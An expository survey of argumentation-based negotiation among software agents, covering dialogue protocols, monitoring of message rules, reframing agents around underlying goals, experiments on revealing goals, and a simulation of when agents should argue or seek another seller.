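Suppose the marketplace's operator runs a program that reads every message and blocks illegal ones. To check step 8, the program finds the buyer's request in step 3 and compares £11,200 with the limit of £12,000. Deciding whether a message is legal, given the messages before it, is called conformance checking.

The same program can't enforce the rule for assertions, because that rule requires the speaker to have an acceptable argument, which depends partly on the speaker's private beliefs. Seller 2 could say the car is safe when its own records show the opposite, and the messages wouldn't reveal the breach. Amgoud's group accept that their rules let agents lie if the agents can construct suitable arguments for the lie.

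McBurney's group conclude that a protocol should refer only to what agents visibly do, because a clever enough agent can fake any state of mind. Their own rules don't fully meet this standard, because they require an agent that opens or enters a dialogue to have a potential need for the product, or to be willing to sell it or give advice about it. A firm that joins only to watch its rivals' prices breaks this rule undetected, and the decision procedure they suggest for sellers even allows a seller to join just to observe.

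A designer can often replace a private condition with a public duty that a monitor can check. Instead of requiring the seller to believe its claim, the rule could require it to supply grounds within two messages of a challenge or withdraw the claim. A liar with a prepared story would still comply, but its statements would be on record if the car arrived without locks. Such a duty needs a time limit. In the purchase game, a seller must answer a seek_info request, if only with an empty list, but the rules set no deadline, so a silent seller isn't in breach as long as the dialogue stays open.

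### Why the standard language was not enough

Designers could take their locutions from an existing standard, FIPA ACL, the Agent Communication Language published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). It has 22 types of message, which agents can use to inform one another, make proposals, accept or reject proposals, and ask questions. The content of a message can be in any language that both agents understand.

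According to Rahwan and colleagues, FIPA ACL has no message for entering or leaving a negotiation, for criticising a particular part of a proposal, or for asking the other agent to justify a claim. An agent can work around this by putting the challenge inside an ordinary message, for example by informing the seller that it demands grounds for the safety claim. But the standard defines only the "inform" part. It doesn't require the seller to answer the challenge or specify what would count as an answer, so two firms can follow the standard and still build agents that treat the same challenge differently.

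FIPA ACL also relies on conditions that outsiders can't check. It defines messages by what must be true before and after an agent sends them, following the theory of the philosophers John Austin and John Searle that to speak is to act. Some of the preconditions concern the sender's sincerity, so they raise the same problem as the rule for assertions. Adding a twenty-third message type would have let agents make challenges, but outsiders still couldn't have checked whether the agents were sincere.

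### Whether the talking ends

More kinds of message also give agents more ways to continue a dialogue forever. Amgoud and colleagues admit that their rules permit an endless series of acceptances, or of challenges to the same claim. In their logic, a plain fact counts as its own support, so if the buyer challenges the claim that the car has child locks, the seller may answer by repeating the claim, and the buyer may challenge it again.

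Amgoud and Parsons, in *Agent dialogues with conflicting preferences*, ruled this out in 2001 by banning repetition. Once an agent has made a move with a particular content, no agent may make that move again. If there are four types of message and 40 possible contents for each, the dialogue can last at most 160 messages. The limit disappears if agents can keep forming new sentences. Ordinary logic treats "the car is safe" and "the car is safe and the car is safe" as different formulas with the same meaning, so an agent can keep making the same claim in longer and longer sentences.

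The ban also blocks some useful messages. A buyer can't ask a second time whether a car is still available, even a week later. In a dialogue with two buyers, only one of them can accept a given claim, because the other would be repeating the move.

Rahwan and colleagues report that in 2002 Paolo Torroni calculated a different kind of limit, the maximum number of messages in a dialogue between the resource-sharing agents he had designed with Sadri and Toni. His proof relies on the particular form of logic programming that drives those agents, and Rahwan's group doubted whether it would carry over to agents built in other ways. The limit therefore helps little in an open marketplace, where nobody knows how the other agents work.

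A dialogue can end without an agreement. In 2000, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons studied whether a designer can tell in advance that a protocol will always end in agreement. They proved that this problem is intractable for logic-based protocols with a message language like FIPA's, which means that no program can answer correctly for every such protocol without sometimes needing an impractical amount of time.

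This result concerns the worst case, and particular protocols can be easy to judge. The purchase game, for example, doesn't guarantee agreement, because any agent may withdraw at any time. Nor should it, since some buyers and sellers have no deal that suits both, and the protocol's designer can't see the preferences that determine whether one exists. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) accordingly linked termination and outcomes to the agents' attitudes, which determine the arguments they can build and the moves they can make.

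McBurney's group proved less about their own game. They showed that agents with suitable decision procedures can produce purchase dialogues without human help. But the procedures also allow an agent to wait, and the proof counts endless silence as a dialogue of empty moves. The group did not establish when dialogues end or how many messages a successful one needs. A designer can force an ending with a deadline, but this may cut off agents that were about to agree.

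### Message standards in 2026

Agents built on language models now have their own message standards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can find another and hand it a task. A2A specifies the message format, a card on which each agent lists what it can do, and a set of states for a task, such as "working", "input required" and "completed".

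Neither standard defines a move for giving or challenging a reason. They also lack a move for making an offer, which FIPA ACL had. An agent can write its reasons in the text of an A2A message, and a language model at the other end can probably interpret them. But A2A doesn't require the receiver to answer, and a monitor has to work out from the wording whether a sentence is an offer, a promise or a question.

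Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, where they had language models bargain in free text over two goods. Their program recorded 27 agreements in 30 negotiations between copies of a small model. When they read the three apparent failures, they found that two were agreements the program had missed. In one, an agent had described the "agreed-upon allocation" without using the word ACCEPT.

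In August 2026 they proposed adding negotiation rules on top of A2A. Their bargaining protocol has three types of message:

| Message | Required content |
|---|---|
| offer | Task, turn number, the share of each issue that the sender wants, deadline |
| accept | Task, turn number, the offer it accepts |
| reject_and_exit | Task, turn number, a code for the reason |

A program between the two agents checks each message before delivery. It returns messages to the sender if they break a firm rule, such as an offer that refers to a past deadline. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, the program delivers it with a note. It also logs everything. The deadline is fixed at the start, so the dialogue is guaranteed to end.

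This is close to the proposal-only protocols of the 1990s, with a reason code added. The code is a label without premises, and the other agent can't challenge it because the message that carries it ends the negotiation.

Two of the proposed rules show how hard it is to write public rules well. One requires the shares of an issue to add up to no more than 1 "across both agents' most recent proposals". Taken literally, this forbids the agents from making incompatible demands. In the ten-hour example, A demanded 8 hours and B demanded 7, so their shares added up to 1.5. Under this rule, B could have demanded at most the 2 hours that A had left. The rule was presumably meant to stop a single offer from giving away more than there is, but a checking program enforces it as written.

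Under the other rule, an agent may not make an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row unless it gives a reason. A monitor can see that an offer is worse if the agent asks for less of everything, but not if it asks for less of one good and more of another, because that depends on how much the agent values each, which is private. An agent that concedes steadily as time passes would also have to explain itself repeatedly.

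Albayaydh and Zhao tested the checks on two Llama models that were far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Every negotiation under the message rules ended in agreement, with or without the checking program. The checks made the results more consistent but hardly changed the value of the deals. The average deal rose from 76 to 78 per cent of the best possible joint value with the smaller model, and fell from 83.5 to 83 per cent with the larger one. Splitting both goods evenly would have achieved 75 per cent.

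The same study also includes rules for a sealed-bid auction in which each bidder first sends a coded fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later. A monitor can confirm that the two match, but it can't tell whether the bid equals the item's value to the bidder. In 30 trials, the larger model's winning bid always equalled the value it had been given, while the smaller model's did so only once. The item went to the right bidder every time, so the outcome didn't reveal this difference.

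A2A allows extensions, so a designer could add assert, question and challenge in the same way as offers. A monitor could then check that a challenge received an answer on time. If the agents argued in a formal logic, the monitor could also check that the premises supported the claim. But if they used ordinary English, a person or program would have to judge whether "it has child locks" is a good enough reason to call a car safe.

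## Car hire or flight: negotiating over the goals behind a request

An agent can also use the reason behind a request without judging whether it is a good reason. Pasquier and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer that wants to hire a car for four days. The seller asks for $400, the buyer offers $150, and the seller makes a final offer of $300. The buyer can't afford it, so the negotiation fails.

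The buyer would pay at most $250 for the car, and the seller would accept no less than $300. Haggling could not produce a deal, because the buyer's reservation price was below the seller's.

In another version of the dialogue, the seller turns down an offer of $200 and asks what the car is for. The buyer says that it wants to drive to a conference in Sydney. The seller replies that a flight would be cheaper, the buyer asks for a ticket at $250, and the seller agrees. Pasquier and colleagues assume that the seller earns $100 on a car at $400 and also on a ticket at $250, which implies these figures:

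| Sale | Price | Cost to the seller | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at the opening price | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Car at the last offer | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Flight | $250 | $150 | $100 |

The seller earns as much from the ticket as it would have earned from the car at its opening price, so it has made no concession. The buyer can get to Sydney for a price it can afford.

This is interest-based negotiation, a form of ABN in which agents reveal and discuss the goals behind their requests. Suggesting another way to reach the same goal is called reframing, a term from the study of human negotiation.

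### From a library window to software

The idea comes from *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 book by Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project. They advised negotiators to focus on people's interests (why they want something) rather than their positions (what they demand). In one of the book's stories, retold in the LitCharts study guide *Getting to Yes*, two men in a library quarrel over a window. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so the librarian opens a window in the next room. The University of Kentucky's notes on the book, *Getting to YES, Roger Fisher and William Ury*, give another example, in which two people want the same orange, one for the fruit and the other for the peel.

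The people with the orange need only divide it differently, but the librarian has to find another way to let in fresh air, and the seller another way to Sydney. Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum applied this reasoning to software agents in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*. They argued that an agent adopts its preferences to pursue particular goals, so another agent may be able to influence those preferences.

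### Goals, plans and mistaken prices

To simulate such dialogues, Pasquier and colleagues gave each agent one main goal and a set of known ways to break goals down. There may be several ways to achieve a goal, and each may require several subgoals, which may in turn require further subgoals or resources. A plan selects one way to achieve each goal and subgoal it includes, down to the resources, and its cost is the total value of those resources.

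Each agent knows every possible plan for every goal and who owns each resource, but not which goal the other agent is pursuing or how it values the resources. The buyer knows that it can fly to Sydney but is wrong about the fare, whereas in the case of the picture and the mirror, one agent didn't know that a mirror could be hung with a screw.

Each agent knows what its own resources are worth but has to estimate the value of the other agent's. In the simulations, this estimate is also the most it will pay. A buyer that estimates car hire is worth $250 will refuse to pay $300, even if attending the conference is worth thousands of dollars to it. This assumption has a large effect on the results, and it differs from most economic models, in which a buyer's limit would depend on how much it gains from the trip and what the alternatives cost.

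The agents bargain with a version of the concession protocol in which they take turns to make offers. Each starts with a margin in its own favour. With a margin of 10 per cent, an agent that values a resource at 100 asks for 110 as a seller or offers 90 as a buyer. Each later offer has a value to the agent halfway between that of its own last offer and that of the offer it has just received.

### Asking why, one level at a time

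If bargaining fails, the agents can try reframing. Suppose the seller starts:

1. It asks the buyer why it needs the resources it requested.
2. The buyer names the goals directly above those resources and the plan it has chosen for them, or it declines to answer.
3. The seller works out all the plans for those goals and costs them with its own estimates. If any of them looks cheaper than the buyer's plan, the seller suggests it. If several do, it suggests the one that would earn it the most.
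4. If it finds nothing cheaper, it asks for the goals one level up and repeats the search. The questions stop when the buyer has no higher goal to name or either agent ends the exchange.
5. If the buyer receives a suggestion, it believes it and revises its estimates.

When both agents have goals of their own, each can question the other. In a worked example by Pasquier and colleagues, agent B needs three of agent A's resources. B would pay at most 1,035 for them and A wants at least 1,039, so the agents fail to reach a deal if they can only bargain. If they can also reframe the negotiation, B first asks why A wants two of B's resources. B knows no cheaper plan for the subgoal A names, so it asks again and learns A's main goal. B knows a cheaper plan for that goal, which uses three other resources that B owns.

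After hearing the suggestion, A wants those resources, so the agents now have something to exchange. A achieves its goal at an estimated cost of 1,191 instead of 1,200, and B achieves a goal that it would otherwise have had to give up. B's advice was sincere, but it left out a third plan that would have let A manage entirely with its own resources, because B would have earned nothing from it.

The suggestion is only that one plan is cheaper than another, with no price given. The agent that receives it raises its estimate for the old plan and lowers its estimate for the new one by equal amounts, until the new one is slightly cheaper. Suppose the buyer thought the car was worth $250 and the flight $450. After the seller's suggestion, it values both at about $350, with the flight $1 below the car. With a margin of 20 per cent, it first offers $280 for a ticket that cost the seller $150, and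 the seller accepts at once. In the dialogue, the buyer had a better idea of the fare and asked for $250. The revision also leaves the buyer willing to pay about $350 for the car it turned down at $300.

An agent picks its cheapest plan and bargains for the resources it lacks. If bargaining fails, both agents switch to reframing. They wait until all the questions are finished to revise their estimates, then bargain again over the plans that now look cheapest. An agent that can only bargain moves straight to its next cheapest plan. In both cases, the negotiation ends when the agents have a deal or run out of plans.

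### Which deals become possible

Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues also approached the question mathematically. Their 2007 paper, *On the benefits of exploiting underlying goals in argument-based negotiation*, sets up a formal framework for comparing the deals that agents can reach by discussing goals with those they can reach by alternating offers. *A formal analysis of interest-based negotiation* (2009) expands the work. To make the problem manageable, they simplified the model used in the simulations, but they also began to study goals that help or hinder one another, which the simulations leave out.

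Discussing goals can lead to more deals in two ways. First, it can correct a mistake that exchanging offers alone would leave uncorrected. A $250 ticket would have suited both agents from the start, but the buyer had misjudged the fare and never asked for one.

The second way depends on how the two agents' goals interact, as an invented variation shows. Suppose the buyer needs the car only for the journey to Sydney, because a colleague will drive it home. The seller needs to move a car to its Sydney branch and expects to pay a driver $120 to do it. If the buyer takes the car there and leaves it, the seller saves the $120:

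| | Ordinary hire | Hire ending in Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the seller accepts | $300 | $300 − $120 = $180 |
| Highest price the buyer accepts | $250 | $250 |
| Prices that suit both | None | $180 to $250 |

The buyer's trip also serves the seller's goal, which makes the car cheaper to supply, though neither agent was wrong about a price. Either agent could say where it wants the car to go and so start the conversation that reveals this.

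Revealing a goal doesn't help if the other agent has no better plan to suggest and no goal of its own that the trip would serve. If the seller needed the car back at its branch the next morning, learning about the trip to Sydney would give it another reason to refuse.

### The simulations

Pasquier and colleagues tested reframing in three types of encounter. In the first, one agent is a buyer with a goal and the other only sells. In the second, both agents have goals, but only one can ask questions and make suggestions. In the third, both can. An earlier version of the study, published in 2007, covered only the third type.

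The researchers drew the value of each resource to its owner at random, between 50 and 500. They had each agent misjudge the value of all the other agent's resources by a fixed percentage, from 70 per cent too low to 70 per cent too high in steps of 5. This gave 29 levels of error for each agent and 841 combinations. For each combination they generated 100 sets of goals and resources, and ran every set twice, once with bargaining alone and once with reframing added. Each type of encounter therefore involved 168,200 negotiations. Every agent had four possible plans and a margin of 20 per cent.

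In the first type of encounter, agents that only bargained reached a deal whenever the buyer needed one, provided the buyer overestimated the seller's resources. When the buyer underestimated them, the agents never reached a deal, and the buyer achieved its goal only if it already owned everything that one of its plans required. When both agents had goals and overestimated each other's resources, they always reached a deal.

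These are the average gains from adding reframing:

| Encounter | Errors | Agent | Extra goals achieved per 100 negotiations | Saving on the plan | Extra gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | Buyer overestimates | Buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both underestimate | Buyer | 13.4 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| | All combinations | Buyer | 2.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| | All combinations | Seller | (has no goal) | (has no plan) | 10.1 |
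| Only B can suggest plans | A underestimates, B overestimates | B | −1.8 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| | All combinations | A | 4.2 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| | All combinations | B | 0.2 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Both can suggest plans | Both overestimate | Both, added together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | All combinations | Both, added together | 8.1 | 67.6 | 16.1 |

The saving on the plan covers only cases in which the agent achieved its goal both with and without reframing. The gain from the deal is the deal's value to the agent minus the value of the worst terms it would have accepted. Failed negotiations count as 0.

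The overall gains are real but small. When both agents can suggest plans, they achieve about 8 more goals per 100 negotiations between them, or 4 each. A plan uses four resources worth 275 each on average, so it costs about 1,100. The two agents save 67.6 between them, so each saves about 3 per cent of the cost of a plan. All the positive averages are statistically significant, but with tens of thousands of comparisons, even a trivial difference would be significant.

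Two of the published averages are also hard to reconcile. The buyer gains 13.4 goals per 100 negotiations when both agents underestimate, but only 4.3 across all the cases in which the buyer underestimates. Both figures can be right only if reframing harms the buyer when the seller overestimates, but Pasquier and colleagues report that a buyer never did worse with reframing.

Reframing takes extra messages, because the agents ask questions and then often bargain again. Pasquier and colleagues show the increase in graphs without giving totals. They consider the number of plans a more serious obstacle, since it grows exponentially with the number of ways to achieve each goal. If a main goal and its two subgoals can each be achieved in two ways, an agent has to work out the cost of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans, even if it only bargains.

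### Where the extra deals come from

Under the model's rules, bargaining alone always fails when the buyer underestimates what the seller's resources are worth, because the seller won't accept less than that worth and the buyer won't pay more than its estimate. The buyer also learns nothing from the bargaining. A person who heard "$300 is my last offer" from several hire firms would conclude that hiring a car costs about $300, but the agent in the simulation keeps its estimate of $250.

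Reframing gives the buyer its only opportunity to correct this, and the correction works in an unexpected way. In an invented case that follows the rules of the simulation, the buyer has two plans and underestimates the seller's resources by 5 per cent:

| | Buyer's own resources | Seller's resources: lowest price | Buyer's estimate before the suggestion | Buyer's estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
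| Plan 1 | 100 | 500 | 475 | About 530 |
| Plan 2 | 400 | 300 | 285 | About 230 |

The buyer prefers plan 1, which would cost 575 in total against 685 for plan 2, but it can't get the resources because it would pay only 475 for them. The seller thinks the buyer's own resources are worth 70 per cent less than they are, so it tells the buyer, sincerely but wrongly, that plan 2 is cheaper. The buyer adjusts both totals to about 630 and tries plan 2, but it now offers even less for that plan than before, and fails. It then returns to plan 1, for which it will now pay up to 530, and makes a deal.

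The seller's suggestion helped because it raised the price the buyer would pay for what it originally wanted. When the buyer in the simulation underestimates, all its estimates start below the seller's lowest prices. A suggestion lowers the buyer's estimate for the new plan and raises its estimate for the old one, so reframing can produce a deal only for a plan whose estimate an earlier suggestion has raised. This part of the simulation doesn't reproduce the switch from the car to the flight, which works because the buyer overestimated the fare.

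Pasquier and colleagues argue that the extra agreements don't depend on the details of their bargaining protocol, since no protocol can produce a deal when no price suits both agents. That is true as long as the estimates stay fixed during bargaining. An agent that raised its estimates after a refusal could make some of the same deals without asking about goals. Agents that learn from offers, such as Zeng and Sycara's, already existed. Pasquier and colleagues don't compare reframing with such an agent, so they can't separate the value of discussing goals from the value of learning about prices.

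### When reframing stops helping

The advantage disappears when the buyer overestimates the car's value, because the agents ask about goals only after bargaining fails. A buyer that thinks a car is worth $500 opens with $400, and the seller accepts. The agents never get to reframing, so the buyer never learns about the $250 flight.

Reframing also helps the buyer less when the seller overestimates the buyer's resources. A buyer that underestimates the seller's resources prefers plans that use many of them. A seller that overestimates the buyer's resources prefers the same plans, so it has fewer alternatives to suggest. Reframing is useless if there is only one way to achieve each goal.

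Giving advice can even harm the adviser. When only B can make suggestions, A reconsiders all its plans after each one, while B drops a plan every time the bargaining fails. B can therefore run out of plans before A does, and must then give up its own goal and act only as a seller. This explains the loss of 1.8 goals per 100 negotiations. Pasquier and colleagues call this a side effect of a procedure they designed for two agents with equal abilities, and suggest that B could keep its last plan.

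Even when both agents can make suggestions, a good one can upset a sequence that would have succeeded. Suppose each agent has three plans and only the combination of A's third and B's third leads to a deal. B tells A after the first failure that A's third plan is the cheapest:

| Attempt | Bargaining alone | With reframing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first and B's first: fails | A's first and B's first: fails |
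| 2 | A's second and B's second: fails | A's third and B's second: fails |
| 3 | A's third and B's third: succeeds | A's first and B's third: fails |
| 4 | (not needed) | A's second, and B has no plan left: fails |

A's third plan comes up too early, before B has reached its own. Such cases were rare in the simulations. In other rare cases, an agent received repeated suggestions until its plans began to change places in a loop. The researchers programmed the agents to detect these loops and return to plain bargaining.

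### The cost of revealing a goal

A buyer that reveals its goal also gives the seller information to use against it. If the seller learns about the conference, it knows that the buyer has to reach Sydney by a certain day. Pasquier and colleagues give a case in which cars are cheaper than flights but the seller earns more on flights. If the seller learns the goal before quoting a price, it may hide that it has cars, or ask more for them, in the hope of selling a flight.

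The approach limits what agents disclose and when. An agent reveals its goals only after bargaining has failed, one level at a time, and may refuse to answer questions. It never has to state its reservation price. The seller in the dialogue has already quoted $400 for a car by the time it hears about Sydney, so it can't easily pretend to have no cars.

Silence about the conference protects the buyer during the first round of bargaining but much less in the next one. The buyer paid $250 for a ticket that cost the seller $150, and it couldn't know that the seller could have gone lower. A price from another airline would have protected it better than silence did. Agents that can deal only with each other, like those in the simulations, don't have that protection.

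The seller can also lie about which plan is cheaper, and the buyer in the model will believe it. Pasquier and colleagues list false suggestions and invented goals among the possible manipulations. They couldn't prove that agents do best by following the prescribed strategy, but they also found no case where an agent could easily work out that it would gain by deviating. They think the complexity that prevented a proof also makes cheating hard to plan.

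But a seller that understands the buyer's updating rule can exploit it with a simple lie. In the case with two plans, an honest seller with accurate estimates would see that plan 1 is cheaper, at 600 against 700, so it would make no suggestion and lose the sale. If the seller falsely said that plan 2 was cheaper, the buyer would raise its limit for plan 1 from 475 to about 530 and buy. The seller has little to lose by trying this, since the bargaining has already failed. The buyer achieves its goal in this case, but the same lie could lead a buyer to pay more than an honest seller would have charged. A safer buyer would ask for a firm quotation on the suggested plan before changing any estimates.

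### Testing disclosure with people

Exploitation depends partly on behaviour, and Pasquier and Rahwan helped to test it with people. In *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation*, Gal, D'souza and colleagues (2009) recruited 22 people to play Colored Trails, a two-player computer game on a board of 25 coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must hand in a chip of the same colour. Players earn 100 points for reaching their own goal square and 10 for each unused chip, so they have a reason to trade. They can see each other's chips and positions but not each other's goal squares.

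Ten people could only make, accept and reject offers. The other 12 could also respond to an offer by asking where the proposer was trying to go, and the proposer could answer or make another offer instead. Gal and colleagues compared the same 65 games under both sets of rules:

| | Offers only | Questions about goals allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in agreement | 38 | 47 |
| Average gain of players who revealed a goal | 23 | 41 |
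| Average gain of players who asked for one | 9 | 8 |

The gains are points above what a player would have scored without trading. The last two rows cover only games in which somebody revealed a goal. For those rows, the "offers only" column gives the results of players in the same positions who couldn't reveal goals.

Players who revealed their goals gained, and those who asked didn't profit at their expense. Most of the players who answered needed help to reach their goal, while most of those who asked didn't. Those who asked could give away chips they didn't need once they knew which ones the other player could use. Across a larger set of 112 games, players answered 76 per cent of the questions, but they asked so seldom that somebody revealed a goal in only 43 per cent of the games. They asked more often when few good trades were available.

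The evidence for more agreements is weaker than it looks from the totals. Sixteen games succeeded only with questions and seven only without them. Gal and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but 23 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 9 per cent of the time. The same few people also played many of the games. The players who needed no help did better overall under the new rules, but mainly in games where nobody revealed a goal, so revealing goals can't directly explain their gain.

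The game also offered less room for exploitation than a sale does. *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation* (Dsouza, Gal and colleagues, 2013) explains that the software always showed a player's true goal, so nobody could invent one. Players traded only chips, so a player who learned the other's goal couldn't charge money for helping to reach it.

Dsouza and colleagues used the recorded games to design a program that decides whether to ask the other player for information. It estimates how likely that player is to answer and compares the trades it can expect with and without the information. In their analysis, it asked only if the chance of an answer was at least 44 per cent. People in the position of asking could expect to lose an average of 6.4 points on the trades that followed, and the program reduced this loss to 5.0.

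## Scheduling work in an agent society: when arguing is worth its cost

In Colored Trails, each player had only one possible partner. In a larger market, a buyer can respond to a refusal by trying another seller or waiting, and either may take less effort than arguing. Karunatillake and Jennings compared these options in *Is it worth arguing?* (2004). They point out that earlier researchers had mostly assumed that agents would argue. The agents of Kraus and colleagues, for example, always argued first, which makes sense when there are only two agents.

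### Work to be done in fixed time slots

Each agent in the simulation has one skill and one task. The task is a fixed sequence of actions, one per time slot, and many of them need skills that the agent lacks. It earns a reward for finishing the task and can earn more by selling its own skill. Karunatillake and Jennings illustrate the market with three agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
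| Skill it has | α | β | γ |
| Reward for its task | £6,000 | £4,000 | £10,000 |
| Skill needed in slot 0 | α | β | β |
| Skill needed in slot 1 | β | α | β |
| Skill needed in slot 2 | γ | α | α |
| Skill needed in slot 3 | α | β | γ |

In slot 3, every agent can do its own work. In slot 1, A and C both need B, which can perform only one action at a time, and in slot 2, B and C both need A. An agent that can't get the skill it needs leaves the slot empty and moves all its remaining actions back by one. It pays a penalty for each extra slot:

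penalty per slot = reward / (planned number of slots × 4)

The researchers chose the constant 4 for their experiments. With that value, an extra slot costs A £375, B £250 and C £625, so C can afford to outbid A for B's time in slot 1. C can do so even after A and B have agreed, because a seller may drop one buyer for a better offer without paying compensation. The penalties stop once a task has taken four times as long as planned.

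The full simulation had 75 agents, 25 with each skill. Tasks lasted 50 slots and paid £10,000 on average, so a typical delay cost £50 per slot. The researchers varied how many agents with each skill an agent knew about, from one to all 25.

### Argue, go elsewhere or wait

An agent can respond to a refusal by arguing, evading the conflict or re-planning. Arguing here means making a series of rising offers to the same seller and using the information that comes with each refusal. Evading means turning to another seller, and re-planning means accepting the delay and trying again in the next slot.

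When a seller refuses an arguing buyer, it says either that it is busy in that slot or that the price is too low, in which case it states its minimum. If it would accept the price at another time, it also lists suitable nearby slots. *Argumentation–Based Negotiation in a Social Context* (Karunatillake, 2006) describes a version of the model in which the buyer raises its offers in steps of £20. Suppose the buyer starts at £100 and the seller wants more than £170. If the seller refuses without giving reasons, the buyer needs five offers to reach £180. If the first refusal states the minimum, the second offer can succeed. If the seller says it is busy, the buyer stops at once, although a higher offer might have led the seller to drop its other customer.

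An evading buyer makes each seller a single offer at the highest price it will pay. Karunatillake works out this ceiling from the cost of waiting. If the market price is £120 and a delay costs £50, the service is worth up to £170 now, because the buyer could instead pay the penalty and get it for £120 in the next slot. The ceiling is lower if the buyer's remaining money, divided evenly among its remaining slots, comes to less than that per slot.

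The researchers combined these responses into six strategies. Two of them approach only one randomly chosen seller per slot. The other four go through all the sellers that the buyer knows, in random order, until one agrees. Under every strategy, the buyer re-plans if nobody agrees. These are the total penalties for all 75 agents, averaged over 50 runs, and the number of messages when everyone knew everyone:

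| Strategy | Penalties, one seller known per skill | Penalties, two known | Penalties, all 25 known | Messages, all 25 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, one seller only | £394,729 | £284,603 | £254,634 | 14,398 |
| Argue, one seller only | £209,011 | £202,435 | £216,523 | 21,473 |
| Always evade | £393,770 | £185,017 | £21,689 | 33,837 |
| Evade, but argue with the last seller | £212,178 | £116,264 | £15,801 | 28,500 |
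| Argue with the first seller, then evade | £215,645 | £139,855 | £14,874 | 38,608 |
| Always argue | £217,114 | £122,414 | £24,919 | 51,425 |

### How the advantage shrinks

If a buyer knows only one seller, that seller is both the first and the last on its list, so the six strategies reduce to two. The agents' tasks were worth about £750,000 in all. Evading agents lost more than half of this to penalties, compared with about 28 per cent for arguing agents. Arguing settled 43 per cent of conflicts, while evading settled 22 per cent.

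Arguers and evaders are willing to pay the same maximum price. An evader offers it at once, while an arguer works up to it. Karunatillake and Jennings explain the gap in results between the two kinds of buyer by the time evaders spend looking for alternatives that don't exist. Prices probably matter too, because an arguer often buys below its maximum and has more money left for later slots.

Always evading became better than always arguing once each agent knew between four and six sellers per skill. When every agent knew all the others, penalties were only 2 or 3 per cent of the value of the tasks under any of the four strategies that went through the whole list. But agents that always argued used about 50 per cent more messages than agents that always evaded, and paid higher penalties.

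The arguing buyers' low prices worked against them, because a seller that has agreed to a low price will soon get a better offer from another arguing buyer, and the first buyer has to start again. An evader pays its maximum, so its agreements are harder to break. Karunatillake also found that always arguing caused fewer delays than always evading (720 against 790), but more of them fell on agents with valuable tasks, so each delay cost about £35 on average instead of £27.

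The two mixed strategies did best in this setting. Compared with always evading, arguing only with the last seller cut penalties by 27 per cent and messages by 16 per cent. Karunatillake attributes the improvement to the period after slot 50. By then, the agents with the most valuable tasks have outbid the others and finished, so demand falls. Sellers that take part in arguments learn this quickly and lower their minimum prices. If buyers only evade, sellers are slow to notice, and the poorer agents wait for services they could have afforded at the new market price.

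The penalties don't quite support Karunatillake's conclusion that selective arguing beats constant arguing at every level of supply. When agents knew two sellers per skill, always arguing led to £122,414 in penalties, while arguing with the first seller and evading the second led to £139,855. Arguing with the last seller was better than both.

Unlike evaders, arguing buyers make several offers and receive reasons. To separate these two effects, the researchers reran the arguing strategies with sellers that gave no reasons. Reasons greatly reduced the number of messages for agents that always argued, but only slightly for those that argued with the last seller. The researchers didn't report penalties for this comparison, so some of the savings they credit to arguing may come from making several offers.

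### Which to try first

Arguing works well as a last resort, as a small example shows. Suppose one seller has refused a buyer's offer. Asking another seller takes two messages, an offer and a reply, and succeeds with probability 0.6. Arguing with the first seller takes six messages and succeeds with probability 0.5. The buyer can expect to use 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 messages if it tries the other seller first, and 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 if it argues first.

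To save messages, a buyer should first try the option with the higher chance of success per message. This ratio is 0.3 for the other seller and about 0.08 for the argument. If the other seller's chance of accepting were only 0.1, its ratio would be 0.05, and the buyer should argue first. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues were looking for such a criterion to build into an agent. This one leaves out the price, any harm from delay and anything the buyer learns for later, but the agent could estimate all its quantities from experience.

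### Why the refusals have to be honest

A buyer that is told a seller's minimum price offers just over it, so a seller would gain by overstating that minimum. If a seller would work for £130 and the buyer would pay up to £170, the seller could claim a minimum of £165 and earn an extra £35. Karunatillake and Jennings rule this out by assuming that agents tell the truth. They also treat every meeting as a single encounter, so trust and reputation play no part. If only the first assumption were dropped, the market would have no protection against lying, because lying would not damage an agent's reputation.

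The researchers' third assumption was that each agent knows everything about its own task. No seller can tell a buyer that it needs a different skill or that its task is worth less than it thinks. A buyer in this market therefore uses a seller's reasons to learn about the seller's position, never to correct its own aims or beliefs about its task.

### Obligations that agents don't know about

*Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) describes a model in which agents can be wrong about the obligations that come with roles such as student and supervisor. An agent may owe a service to anyone who holds a certain other role, and must pay a set penalty if it refuses.

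An obligation can make a deal possible. Suppose an action is worth £800 to the buyer, which can offer at most £799, and a seller with no obligation asks for at least £1,000, so they can't agree. But if the seller owes the buyer this service and would have to pay £400 for refusing, it does better to accept any offer above £600 than to refuse.

The seller may not know that it holds the role in question, or that the buyer holds the matching one. In that case, it refuses and pays nothing. The buyer expected £400, so it asks the seller to justify the difference. Each agent states the roles and obligations behind its figure, and they correct whatever is false or missing.

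The researchers simulated 30 agents, each with 20 to 30 actions worth £1,000 on average, and hid between 0% and 100% of the information about roles. All agents could claim penalties after a failed negotiation. In one version they also argued when a payment was lower than expected, and in the other they accepted it.

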